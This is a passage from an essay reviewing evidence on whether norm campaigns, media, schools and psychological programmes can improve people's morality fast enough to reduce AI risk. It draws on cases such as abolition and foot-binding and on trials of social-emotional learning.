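Most people think morality is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) found this belief in at least 60 countries, and found evidence that people have held it for at least 70 years. But surveys have also asked people about the present, for instance how kind or honest others are now. If morality had been declining for decades, those answers should have become more negative over time, and they did not.

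Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion of moral decline comes from two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks grim. Bad memories also tend to fade, or lose their emotional force, faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was.

People's reports of how others behave have stayed about the same over time, which is evidence against rapid improvement as well as decline. If people had become much kinder, these reports should have improved noticeably. But people may have raised their standards and now judge behaviour more severely than their grandparents would have, so the reports could have stayed the same even if behaviour improved somewhat.

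Experiments avoid this problem because they record what people do. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan et al., 2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. In every study, strangers played games, such as the public goods game, in which players gained more by being selfish. Cooperation rose slightly over that period.

This is the closest thing to a long-run measure of the behaviour that AI safety needs. The change is in the right direction, but far too slow to matter within two or even ten years. The evidence is also limited because most of the players were students in laboratories, with little at stake.

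The illusion of moral decline could add to the risk from AI. People who wrongly believe that others are becoming more selfish have less reason to trust them, and distrust makes a race to build AI harder to stop. Correcting this belief should be easier than improving people's character, but it would help only where the distrust was mistaken.

### Will moral progress continue?

Supporters of the more hopeful plans sometimes point to the moral progress of the past few centuries. Slavery is illegal everywhere, women can vote in almost every country that holds elections, and openly racist laws have become rare. If this progress has an underlying cause that is still at work, perhaps we can expect more. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this argument weak in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). But they are asking whether most powerful people will eventually agree on the right moral view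 and act on it, which is a much higher standard than avoiding an AI catastrophe.

One objection to the claim that humanity is discovering moral truth is that our values come from the same history we are judging, so it is no surprise that the past seems to have been moving towards them. This objection is serious, but a plan to avoid an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the claim being true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think we overlook the ways the world has become worse. Imprisonment has grown enormously. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Factory farming shows that a new technology can multiply cruelty even if nobody becomes crueller. AI could likewise greatly increase the harm people do, even if a population's values stayed the same or improved a little.

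Even real progress may have causes that won't last. Liberal values might have spread by luck, because liberal countries industrialised early and won the wars of the twentieth century, though nobody can rerun history to check. They might also have spread because globalisation rewarded countries for conforming. Jackson and Medvedev's results count against this explanation, at least for recent decades, since countries moved apart on many values while trading more with one another.

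A third possibility is that modern economies favour liberal societies, perhaps because free and educated workers are more productive. If so, progress might stop once AI did most of the work and human labour lost its economic value. But if people become tolerant because they feel secure, as Inglehart argues, an AI economy that made everyone secure should make them more tolerant still. Alexander and colleagues found that acceptance of sexual freedoms grew most where people's lives had improved most, but they measured improvement by income, education, equality, family size and life expectancy combined. These have usually improved as people's work became more valuable, so the data can't show which explanation is right. The outcome may depend on who owns the machines, because people without wages would be secure only if somebody chose to support them.

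MacAskill and Moorhouse's last reason is that much past progress came from people who demanded better treatment for themselves, through protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. The data on implicit bias fit this idea only loosely. Bias about race and sexuality fell while large movements were campaigning on both, but disabled people have campaigned too, and implicit bias against them hardly changed. Many opponents of the slave trade had never been enslaved, so people do sometimes organise on behalf of others. Future generations, who would lose the most in an AI catastrophe, will have to depend on that kind of help.

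## Can a campaign change a norm within a few years?

A norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it too. Campaigners have sometimes overturned norms much faster than younger generations could replace older ones. The table gives dates for four famous cases, with abolition split in two.

| Norm | First organised campaign | Result | Years |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| British slave trade | 1787 | Parliament banned it in 1807 | 20 |
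| Slavery in British colonies | 1823 | Parliament voted to end it in 1833 | 10 |
| Chinese foot-binding | 1874 | National ban in 1912, very unusual by 1950 | 38 to 76 |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1992 | 122 states signed a ban in 1997 | 5 |
| Use of nuclear weapons | late 1940s | No use in war since 1945 | unclear |

None of these campaigns would have met a two-year deadline, and only two would have met a ten-year one. They are also famous because they succeeded, so they are not a representative sample. Many of the governments that renounced war as an instrument of policy in the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact were at war eleven years later.

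### The abolition of slavery

In 1787, twelve men in London, most of them Quakers, formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Public opinion moved within five years. By 1792, about 390,000 people had signed petitions, and the House of Commons had voted to end the trade gradually. But the House of Lords stalled, and war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, so the ban did not pass until 1807.

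The ban did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. Campaigners founded a society against slavery itself in 1823, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 made slavery look harder to maintain. In 1833, Parliament passed an act that changed what slave owners could do without needing to improve their values. The act paid them £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and forced most of the people it freed to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

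Historians disagree about whether abolition had to happen. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the Atlantic trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, an expense that is hard to explain as self-interest.

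In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill goes further. Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he argues that abolition depended on an unusual movement arising in one country at one time, and that without it slavery might have lasted far longer. But Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and in the 1790s enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves by revolution. These events count against MacAskill's view, but not decisively, because Quakers and radicals on both sides of the Atlantic influenced one another. If he is right, moral campaigns can matter enormously, but we have less reason to expect the next one to succeed.

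### Who ended foot-binding?

For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and bandaged them tightly to keep the feet tiny. The practice was agonising and sometimes fatal. An imperial attempt to abolish it in 1665 failed, as did an edict in 1847.

Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, credits a new kind of campaign with ending footbinding in China. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chinese reformers took up the idea, and a society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive generations of girls, since most of the women with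 bound feet in 1899 would still have been alive twenty years later.

In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah also credits the campaign, and stresses that educated Chinese people came to see the custom as a national disgrace. The blogger rosehadshar (2022) objects in *How moral progress happens* that Appiah ignores economics and treats the ban as the end of the practice. In the countryside, most families gave it up only in the 1920s and 1930s.

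The anthropologists Bossen and Gates interviewed about 1,800 elderly women in rural China and reached a very different conclusion. As Bossen told CNN (2017), foot-binding made young girls sit still and do boring handwork, such as spinning, for hours each day. It died out when factory-made and imported cloth made that work worth little.

The statistics behind this theory are disputed. In Bossen and Gates's data, the odds of having bound feet were 2.14 times as high for girls who earned income from handwork as for other girls. Another team used mostly the same survey, controlled for more factors and found such girls only 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet. Part of that gap may come from the difference between odds and probabilities. If half of the other girls had bound feet, odds 2.14 times as high would mean that 68% of the handworkers did, making them 1.36 times as likely to have bound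 feet. Girls with bound feet also didn't produce more yarn, which is a bigger problem for the theory.

Still, the campaign can't have persuaded many villagers directly. Most of the women in the survey were illiterate, and Gates's respondents almost never reported hearing propaganda against foot-binding. Two thirds of the women had known as girls that the government prohibited it, but they were no less likely than the others to have had their feet bound. After a week of reading secondary sources, rosehadshar concludes that the campaign brought the change forward by years or possibly decades in cities, but probably didn't affect its timing in the countryside.

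That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it isn't encouraging for AI safety. Economic pressures favored the campaign against foot-binding, but they would work against a campaign for restraint in AI.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Four years later, Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside the usual United Nations talks, where a single country could block agreement. A total of 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997, and its members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

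The landmine ban is the fastest of the four cases, and it required very little moral improvement. Most armies could manage without landmines, and few voters had to give up anything. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined when it required little sacrifice, but all five gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, because they feared Russia after it invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a vast scale.

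The norm against using nuclear weapons has lasted much longer, although no single campaign created it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders held back partly because they feared retaliation and partly because using the weapons had come to seem wrong. The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, even though North Vietnam had none. Tannenwald credits the taboo to peace movements, governments without nuclear weapons and the moral doubts of some leaders. It already had some force in 1953, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said it would have to be destroyed.

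Sceptics reply that leaders had practical reasons too, such as a lack of good targets and fear of setting a precedent. The public's commitment also looks weak. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it spared the United States a ground war expected to kill 20,000 of its soldiers. The taboo seems to depend more on a few leaders than on a change in public attitudes.

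### Why a practice can suddenly collapse

Mackie explains the speed of the change in China by treating foot-binding as a convention, like driving on the left. Even parents who hated the custom bound their daughters' feet, because they expected no respectable family to accept a bride with natural feet. They would have been better off if everyone had stopped, but a family that stopped alone risked its daughter's chance of marriage.

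Swedes switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a Sunday in September 1967, and they didn't have to become morally better to do it. In Pakistan, where people drive on the left, a religious party once told pious people to drive on the right. It withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

A practice like foot-binding can end without an order from the government. Imagine a village of ten families, each of which will stop once enough others have. The first will stop whatever the others do, the second needs one other family to stop, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. The first family stops, so the second does too, then the third, and soon nobody in the village binds feet.

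Now suppose the second family needs two others to stop first, instead of one. The first family stops, and the other nine carry on. The two villages would look almost the same in an opinion survey, so it would be very difficult to predict which one was about to change.

A pledge can change the outcome in the second village. If the first two families agree to stop together, the third has the two examples it needs, and the rest follow. The Chinese pledges also covered sons, so a girl with natural feet could find a husband among the other members. A pledge society could therefore survive and recruit long before it was big enough to change the whole country.

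Mackie learned in 1998 that villages in Senegal had independently devised a similar pledge to end female genital cutting, and that it was spreading. But the theory may not fit that practice everywhere. If cutting were a convention of this kind, either almost everyone in a community would practice it or almost no one would. Charles Efferson and colleagues studied 45 communities in Sudan and found many with rates in between.

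### A tipping point in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tried to make a social convention collapse suddenly. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name.

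The researchers then added people who had secretly agreed to always use the same new name. In five groups these committed players made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups they made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other players switched. In one case, one more committed player made the difference between failure and success.

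Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal threshold. The players had no reason to care which name won, whereas people may be deeply attached to a real custom or profit from it. The researchers' mathematical model predicts that a slightly larger minority could overcome some attachment to the old convention, but they didn't test this on people. It would also be hard to recruit a quarter of the population, which in the United States would mean more than 65 million adults who never wavered.

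In a later experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, a norm gradually became bad for most players, but many groups still kept it. This happened even when players chose the penalties for breaking the norm themselves, because they set them too high. Helping players see that they would all gain from a change led most groups to abandon the norm.

### Radio and television dramas

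Extremists in Rwanda used radio to encourage the genocide of 1994. Ten years later, the organisation LaBenevolencija began broadcasting *New Dawn*, a soap opera about two feuding communities in which a young couple fall in love across the divide and others speak out against violent leaders. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck tested the show's effects on 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and chose one of each pair at random to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Research assistants played four episodes a month for a year.

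The listeners' beliefs about the causes of violence hardly changed, and they became less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover, even though the programme taught that they can. But they became more supportive of marriage between groups and of speaking out. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40% chance after hearing *New Dawn*. When Paluck gave each community a stereo to share, people in the *New Dawn* communities raised seven objections to the first suggestion about who should look after it, compared with one in the other communities.

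Paluck concludes that changing what people think is normal may be more useful than changing what they personally believe, but the questionnaire doesn't separate the two very well. One question about norms was what people told their own children about marriage, and another was whether it was naive to trust. The answer to either could be a personal opinion. Answers to the question most clearly about other people's behaviour, whether there was mistrust in the community, showed no significant change.

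Such programmes may also do harm. In her next trial, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Paluck added a talk show that encouraged listeners to discuss a similar soap opera. They discussed it more, but also became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

A much larger trial in southern Nigeria tested *MTV Shuga*, a television drama partly about HIV. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco recruited 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 at 80 screening locations and showed some of them the drama and others a different series, according to J-PAL's *MTV Shuga*. Eight months later, those who had seen the drama were about twice as likely to get an HIV test. Some viewers also received information about what other young people thought, but this made no detectable difference. A drama can apparently change behaviour by persuading people one at a time, although persuading someone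 to take a test that may protect their own health is easier than persuading them to make a sacrifice for strangers.

### Telling people what their neighbours think

Telling people that a norm has already changed may be the quickest way to change it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed.

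The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who hadn't heard the number, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. Three to five months later, the informed men were also more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (16% against 6%) or interviewed for one (6% against 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of the wives ended up with jobs.

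In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between working from home and doing similar work outside the home for 20% more pay. Of the women who first learned how many Saudi men supported women working outside the home, 33% chose the outside job, compared with 18% of the others. These are large effects for a single piece of information, but the information worked by revealing support that already existed. In a national survey in 2010–2011, 77% of Saudi men had said they supported women working outside the home.

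Later studies have partly confirmed the result. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) found the same mistake among 477 Saudi university students. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the claim that family life suffers when a mother works full-time, and on that question the students guessed one another's views fairly well. Correcting their mistake about women's work had no effect on most of their related beliefs and made one of them less favourable. The paper also cites a review which found that such corrections have larger effects immediately afterwards than later.

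In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar correction with 1,732 couples in Colombia. Men became 9 percentage points more likely to put their wives forward for a scarce career opportunity, although their own attitudes didn't change and the women's choices changed little. In Germany, Hermes, Krauß and colleagues found in *The Causal Impact of Gender Norms on Mothers’ Employment Attitudes and Expectations* that over 70% of mothers of young children thought the people in their city were more conservative about working mothers than they really were. Learning the truth did change these mothers' own attitudes to work.

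### Could a norm of restraint in AI spread as quickly?

Norms seem to change fastest when people can see whether others are complying, the rule is clear, many people already doubt the old practice in private, and they give up little by changing. Private doubt about the race to build AI is already common. In a recent survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Nobody has shown that company leaders underestimate one another's doubts, as the Saudi men did, but if they do, publishing anonymous surveys of the leaders could help within months.

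Compliance with a norm against dangerous AI would be hard to see, and the rule would be hard to state clearly. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but a company can use a dangerous system internally without outsiders knowing. "Never use a nuclear weapon" is a much clearer rule than "never build an AI system that is too dangerous". A limit on the computing power used for training would be clearer, but more efficient training methods could soon make it obsolete.

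A bigger obstacle is that an AI company that stopped could lose its business to a rival, while most people who came to support same-sex marriage gave up nothing. The incentives may even run the opposite way from those in Mackie's theory, where a family has a strong reason to stop foot-binding once nine families in ten have stopped. If nine AI developers in ten stopped, the tenth might have more to gain from carrying on than it did before.

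Partial success is also worth less. If nine in ten families stop foot-binding, nine in ten girls escape it. If nine in ten developers stop, the last one might still cause a catastrophe, though perhaps later than a race would have. Suppose each of ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them keep to it is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

With only three developers it would be 86%, so restraint is easier to maintain while few companies can build the most dangerous systems.

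The comparison with foot-binding is more hopeful if developers race mainly because they fear each other. Each might then be glad to stop if the others did, and a pledge that took effect only once all of them had signed could work much as the Chinese pledges did. They would need a way to check that everyone was complying, and a single developer determined to win whatever the consequences could still ruin the agreement.

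The nuclear taboo shows that a few bitter rivals can keep to a norm for more than eighty years. But it forbids only the use of nuclear weapons. Ten states have built them, and only South Africa has dismantled an arsenal it built. With advanced AI, building the system may itself be the dangerous step.

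## Can schools and childhood programmes raise better people?

Schools reach almost every child, including those whose parents would ignore a campaign. A few childhood programmes have made participants more generous, fairer or less likely to commit crimes, sometimes for years. But the largest trials of ordinary classroom programmes have found little or no effect, and even an excellent programme would not change the adult population until its pupils grew up.

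### What children do in these lessons

The most common approach is social and emotional learning (SEL), which teaches children to manage their feelings, see other people's points of view, get on with others and make responsible decisions. In a typical programme, a teacher gives lessons from a detailed plan once or twice a week for a school year. The teacher might use puppets to act out a quarrel, ask the class what each puppet feels, and have pupils role-play ways to settle the quarrel.

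These are mostly skills rather than values. A child who learns to read other people's feelings may become kinder or better at manipulating people, so we also need to know whether behaviour improves.

Durlak, Weissberg and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of enhancing students' social and emotional learning*, combined studies of 213 programmes with 270,034 pupils. According to *The Effect of Social–Emotional Learning Programs*, the average programme improved social and emotional skills by 0.57 standard deviations (SD), but improved positive social behaviour by only 0.24 SD and reduced conduct problems by only 0.22 SD. Cipriano and colleagues (2023), in *The state of evidence for social and emotional learning*, updated the evidence to 2020 with 424 studies of 575,361 pupils in 53 countries. *Understanding the Use of Social and Emotional Learning in Elementary Schools* reports the overall effect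 in these studies as 0.19 SD in the short term and 0.17 SD in the long term.

The newest review, *Universal Social and Emotional Learning Toolkit technical report* (Keenan, Mallion and colleagues, 2026), looks more closely at violence. It estimates that SEL reduces violence by 0.18 SD, equivalent to 12% of young people becoming involved in violence instead of 16%. The review reports very high confidence in this finding, which is more than the evidence supports, because the result is no longer statistically significant after a correction for studies that measured several related outcomes (p = 0.056). The average effect on helping others was only 0.08 SD and could also be due to chance.

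The results also vary widely from study to study. If the true effects on violence follow a bell curve with the spread that Keenan and colleagues estimate, about three in ten would be harmful. A government that introduced one of these programmes therefore could not count on the average result.

### Two large trials that found almost nothing

In 2004, the US Department of Education began a trial of seven programmes, including some of the best known. Researchers randomly assigned 84 schools to use one of them or to carry on as usual, and followed more than 6,000 pupils from about age eight to eleven. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) reports no evidence that the programmes improved pupils' social and character development. When the researchers pooled all seven programmes, 2 of 60 estimated effects were statistically significant,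 compared with about 3 expected by chance. When they analysed each programme separately, 16 of 420 effects were significant, compared with 21 expected by chance. Of those 16 effects, nine were beneficial and seven harmful.

One programme, Love in a Big World, made pupils more altruistic in its first year. By the third year that gain had disappeared, and pupils felt less safe at school than those in the comparison group, according to *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010).

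Some researchers who had worked with the programmes objected to the trial's conclusions. Mark Greenberg, who studied one of them, pointed out that if 80% of pupils start with no behaviour problems, an improvement among the rest is hard to see. Allen Ruby, who co-wrote the report, replied that the research teams had agreed to the design in advance and had expected the programmes to help everyone. He said that if only a troubled minority benefits, schools should perhaps work with that minority instead. Brian Flay, whose wife founded another of the programmes, thought the effects needed more time to appear in poor neighbourhoods.

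The British MYRIAD trial tested mindfulness, which trains people to notice their thoughts and feelings without reacting to them at once. The trial compared ten mindfulness lessons with normal teaching among 8,376 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14, in 84 schools (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*). After a year, the lessons made no detectable difference to pupils' risk of depression, well-being, or social and emotional difficulties. Pupils in both groups rated their own prosocial behaviour at 7.4 out of 10 on average.

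Poor teaching or low attendance can't easily explain this failure, because independent assessors judged the teachers competent and pupils attended nine of the ten lessons on average. But the pupils rated the course 4.7 out of 10 and hardly practised at home. MYRIAD was mainly a trial of mental health, so it is weaker evidence about moral improvement than the American trial is.

### Why the averages look better

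Part of the explanation is that the control schools in both trials were already teaching similar things. In the American study, between 20% and 36% of control teachers used activities meant to build character, compared with about 70% in the programme schools. If such activities improve behaviour by 0.2 SD and the gap in use is about 42 percentage points, the trial would find a difference of only

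0.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08 SD

which is easy to miss. This would rescue the programmes' reputation to some extent, but it isn't good news for anyone who hopes to use them to make people better than they are now. More than 80% of American school principals said that their schools used an SEL curriculum in 2023–24, according to The Hechinger Report. Whatever good these lessons do, the United States already has most of it.

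The averages also include many small trials run by people with a stake in the result. Wigelsworth, Lendrum and colleagues, in *The impact of trial stage, developer involvement and international transferability*, cite a review of psychiatric treatments in which trials with a declared conflict of interest were nearly five times as likely to report success. Manuel Eisner, who compiled the figures on medieval homicide, suggests that such gaps may arise because developers bias their trials, perhaps without meaning to, or because they make sure that teachers deliver the programme properly. Either way, a school that buys the programme without its developer should expect weaker results. But when Wigelsworth and colleagues compared 89 SEL studies, the differences did not always go in the direction they had predicted, so developers' involvement can't be the whole explanation.

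Some of the studies in a recent dispute over whether social and emotional learning (SEL) raises test scores are weak. Education Next's *Do Universal SEL Programs Raise Test Scores?* examines a 2025 review of 40 studies and finds that the median study had just 337 pupils. The review also counted one trial three times. Large, rigorous trials in education usually find small effects whatever they test. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) looked at 141 British and American trials of ways to raise attainment, with 1.2 million pupils, and found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations.

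A reasonable guess is that a typical SEL programme, added to what schools already do, improves behaviour by less than 0.1 SD.

### Programmes that worked better

Some trials have found larger changes, usually because the programme was more intensive or had a narrower aim.

In Germany, Fabian Kosse and colleagues studied about 600 children aged seven to nine from disadvantaged families in Cologne and Bonn. They randomly offered some a mentor, usually a university student, who spent an afternoon with the child each week for a year. The pair might cook, visit a zoo or just talk. The researchers measured prosociality by combining children's choices in games with their trust in others and their mothers' reports of everyday helpfulness. The mentored children scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and the gain remained two years after the mentoring ended.

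This is some of the best evidence that a programme can make children more prosocial, and the programme didn't involve any moral instruction. But it would be hard to offer to everyone. Germany has roughly 750,000 children in each year group and about 2.9 million students in higher education, so giving every child a student mentor for one year would require about a quarter of all students every year. Mentoring only the poorest children would be much easier, but they are not especially likely to make decisions about AI as adults.

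Sule Alan and colleagues tested lessons in perspective-taking in a trial with more than 6,000 children at 80 Turkish primary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. Pupils who had the lessons were less violent towards one another, formed more friendships between Turks and Syrians, and were more trusting and generous in games with real rewards. They were also more generous to anonymous children at other schools, which suggests that they had learned more than how to get on with classmates. The researchers measured these results at the end of the programme, so the trial can't show whether they lasted into adulthood.

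The economists Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran followed about 14,000 teenagers in 314 government schools in the Indian state of Haryana. In half of the schools, pupils regularly discussed gender equality in class for more than two years. The classes made their attitudes more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to changing 16% of the answers that would otherwise have opposed it. The effect persisted two years after the classes ended. Pupils also reported behaving more equally, for example by sharing housework, but the evidence was weaker on measures that didn't rely on self-reports.

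That result is impressive for a programme on this scale. But the programme changed views on a single subject that the class had discussed at length, so it doesn't follow that schools could make pupils more moral in general by the same amount.

### Preschool and adult crime

The Perry preschool in Ypsilanti, Michigan, is the most famous case of a childhood programme that reduced crime. In the 1960s, researchers assigned 123 poor Black children to a group that attended the preschool or one that didn't. The preschool group had classes every weekday morning from the age of three or four, usually for two years, and a teacher visited each family weekly. By the age of 40, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested at least five times, compared with 55% of the other group. The share arrested at least once for a violent crime was 32%, compared with 48%.

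These effects are large and lasted for decades. But only 58 children attended, so the difference in frequent arrests amounts to about 11 people. A similar trial in North Carolina, the Abecedarian Project, gave children full-time care from infancy. The children did better in education, but the trial found no clear reduction in crime by the age of 21. The Perry children may have avoided crime because they had better jobs and more to lose, rather than because their values had changed.

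Tennessee ran a large state preschool programme that filled its places by lottery. Kelley Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied. By about age twelve, the children who had won a place had lower test scores and had broken school rules more often than those who had not. Tennessee's programme was quite different from Perry's, and the children who lost the lottery had better alternatives than poor children did in the 1960s. Even so, the result is a reason not to estimate the benefits of a national programme by multiplying Perry's benefits by the number of children in a country.

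The American programme Fast Track selected 891 young children who were already unusually aggressive and gave half of them ten years of support, including social skills training, tutoring and help for their parents. At 25, 59% of the supported group had at least one serious behavioural, emotional or drug problem, compared with 69% of the rest. Programmes of this kind come closest to reaching people who might become dangerous, but most of the supported group still had serious problems, and few people with such problems would ever want to destroy civilisation.

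### Does teaching ethics make people behave more ethically?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer ran an experiment with 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside. Some read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

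The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. A second study by the same team found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, but it compared students who took the class with students who didn't, rather than assigning them at random.

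The receipts matter because students who want to please a lecturer can give the survey answer they think the lecturer wants, but are less likely to change their lunch to do so. In an experiment at another American college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk about meat, health and climate change, and the students ate less meat for at least three years.

One class can therefore change what some people do. But the students could act on the lesson several times a week, sacrificed almost nothing by choosing the vegetarian meal, and gave no rival an advantage. An engineer who refuses to help release an unsafe AI system may lose their job, and the company can give the work to someone else.

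If studying ethics made people better in general, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors about voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with their mothers and other behaviour, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists behaved about the same as other professors. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with just under 20% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, not detectably different from the 45% of professors outside philosophy. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries found the same overall, except that ethicists there did eat less meat.

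This comparison has no random assignment, so ethicists might have behaved worse if they had studied something else. But a whole career of moral philosophy makes so little visible difference that a few more hours of it seem unlikely to transform a population.

For younger children, the best-known form of moral discussion is Philosophy for Children, in which pupils sit in a circle and debate questions such as whether it is ever right to lie. An English trial in 48 primary schools reported small gains in reading and mathematics, but a second trial, in nearly 200 schools, found none. Both mainly measured attainment, so they provide little evidence of whether the pupils became better people. A separate English study found small improvements in how pupils rated their own social skills, but it didn't assign schools at random.

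### Schools can teach bad values too

China introduced new politics textbooks in its secondary schools between 2004 and 2010, one group of provinces at a time. Davide Cantoni and colleagues used this timetable to compare about 2,000 students at Peking University, some taught from the old books and some from the new. Government documents had stated what pupils were supposed to learn. Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government, were more sceptical of free markets, and held views of democracy closer to the official one. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

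Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that, half a century after the Second World War, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Schools were only part of the regime's propaganda, but the finding shows that beliefs taught in childhood can last for decades after a regime falls.

The Indian classes and the Chinese textbooks both changed attitudes in the direction their designers wanted. A plan to improve humanity through schools therefore depends on who controls the curriculum. Democratic countries would probably argue for years about what to include. An autocracy could act sooner, but would be more likely to teach loyalty than concern for strangers.

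### Waiting for the pupils to grow up

A pupil who is 12 in 2027 will be 22 in 2037. Suppose that in 2027 every school begins to teach its 12-year-olds a course that improves their behaviour by 0.2 SD for life, and repeats it for each new year group. This is more than most large trials have found. If each year group makes up about 1.5% of adults, as in the earlier example of cohort replacement, the course would have these effects:

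| Year | Age of the first pupils | Year groups that have reached 18 | Share of all adults | Average gain across all adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2029 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2037 | 22 | 5 | 7.5% | 0.015 SD |
| 2057 | 42 | 25 | 37.5% | 0.075 SD |

*Assumes that the course reaches every pupil and that its effect never fades.*

A government would be reckless to introduce an untested course everywhere at once. If it spent five years on trials and teacher training first, the oldest pupils to have taken the course would be 17 in 2037, and it would have reached no adults. If the government taught every age group from the start, ten cohorts would have grown up by 2037, but the average gain would still be only 0.03 SD.

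The effect on elections would also be small. Suppose the course raised support for an AI treaty by 14 percentage points among those who took it, as much as the class on meat shifted opinion within days. National support would then be about 1 point higher in 2037 and 5 points higher in 2057. That could decide a close vote if the former pupils still held that opinion and voted.

The effect on potential attackers could be larger. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of 0.2 SD cut their number by 63%. If the same reduction applied among everyone who had taken the course, there would be about 5% fewer potential attackers in 2037 and 24% fewer in 2057. But no trial has measured anyone's willingness to commit mass murder.

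Schools can contribute almost nothing within two years. Universities could do slightly more, since a student who is 20 in 2027 might work for an AI company by 2029, but few companies let new employees decide whether to release a system. In ten years, people who left school long before the course began would still run nearly every government and company. Schools would need about thirty years to change many of the people in charge. A country that expects to have that long has good reason to pay now for more trials like those in Germany and India, and to keep following the children until they are adults.

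## Do psychological programmes make adults less violent or prejudiced?

Programmes for adults can work sooner than programmes for pupils, because a course of therapy takes months and the people who take it are already old enough to do harm. The best results come from therapy for young men who are often involved in violence. Attempts to make ordinary adults less prejudiced or hostile have mostly produced small changes, and some of these fade within weeks.

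### What happens in the sessions

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts, question them and practise reacting differently. Therapists have long used it for depression and anxiety, and it may also prevent violence, because many fights start when someone hastily misreads another person's intentions. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man* gives the example of someone who sees a stranger scowl and assumes the scowl is meant for him. Counsellors teach boys to ask what a camera would have seen. It would have recorded the scowl but not the reason for it, and the stranger might only be annoyed about a parking ticket.

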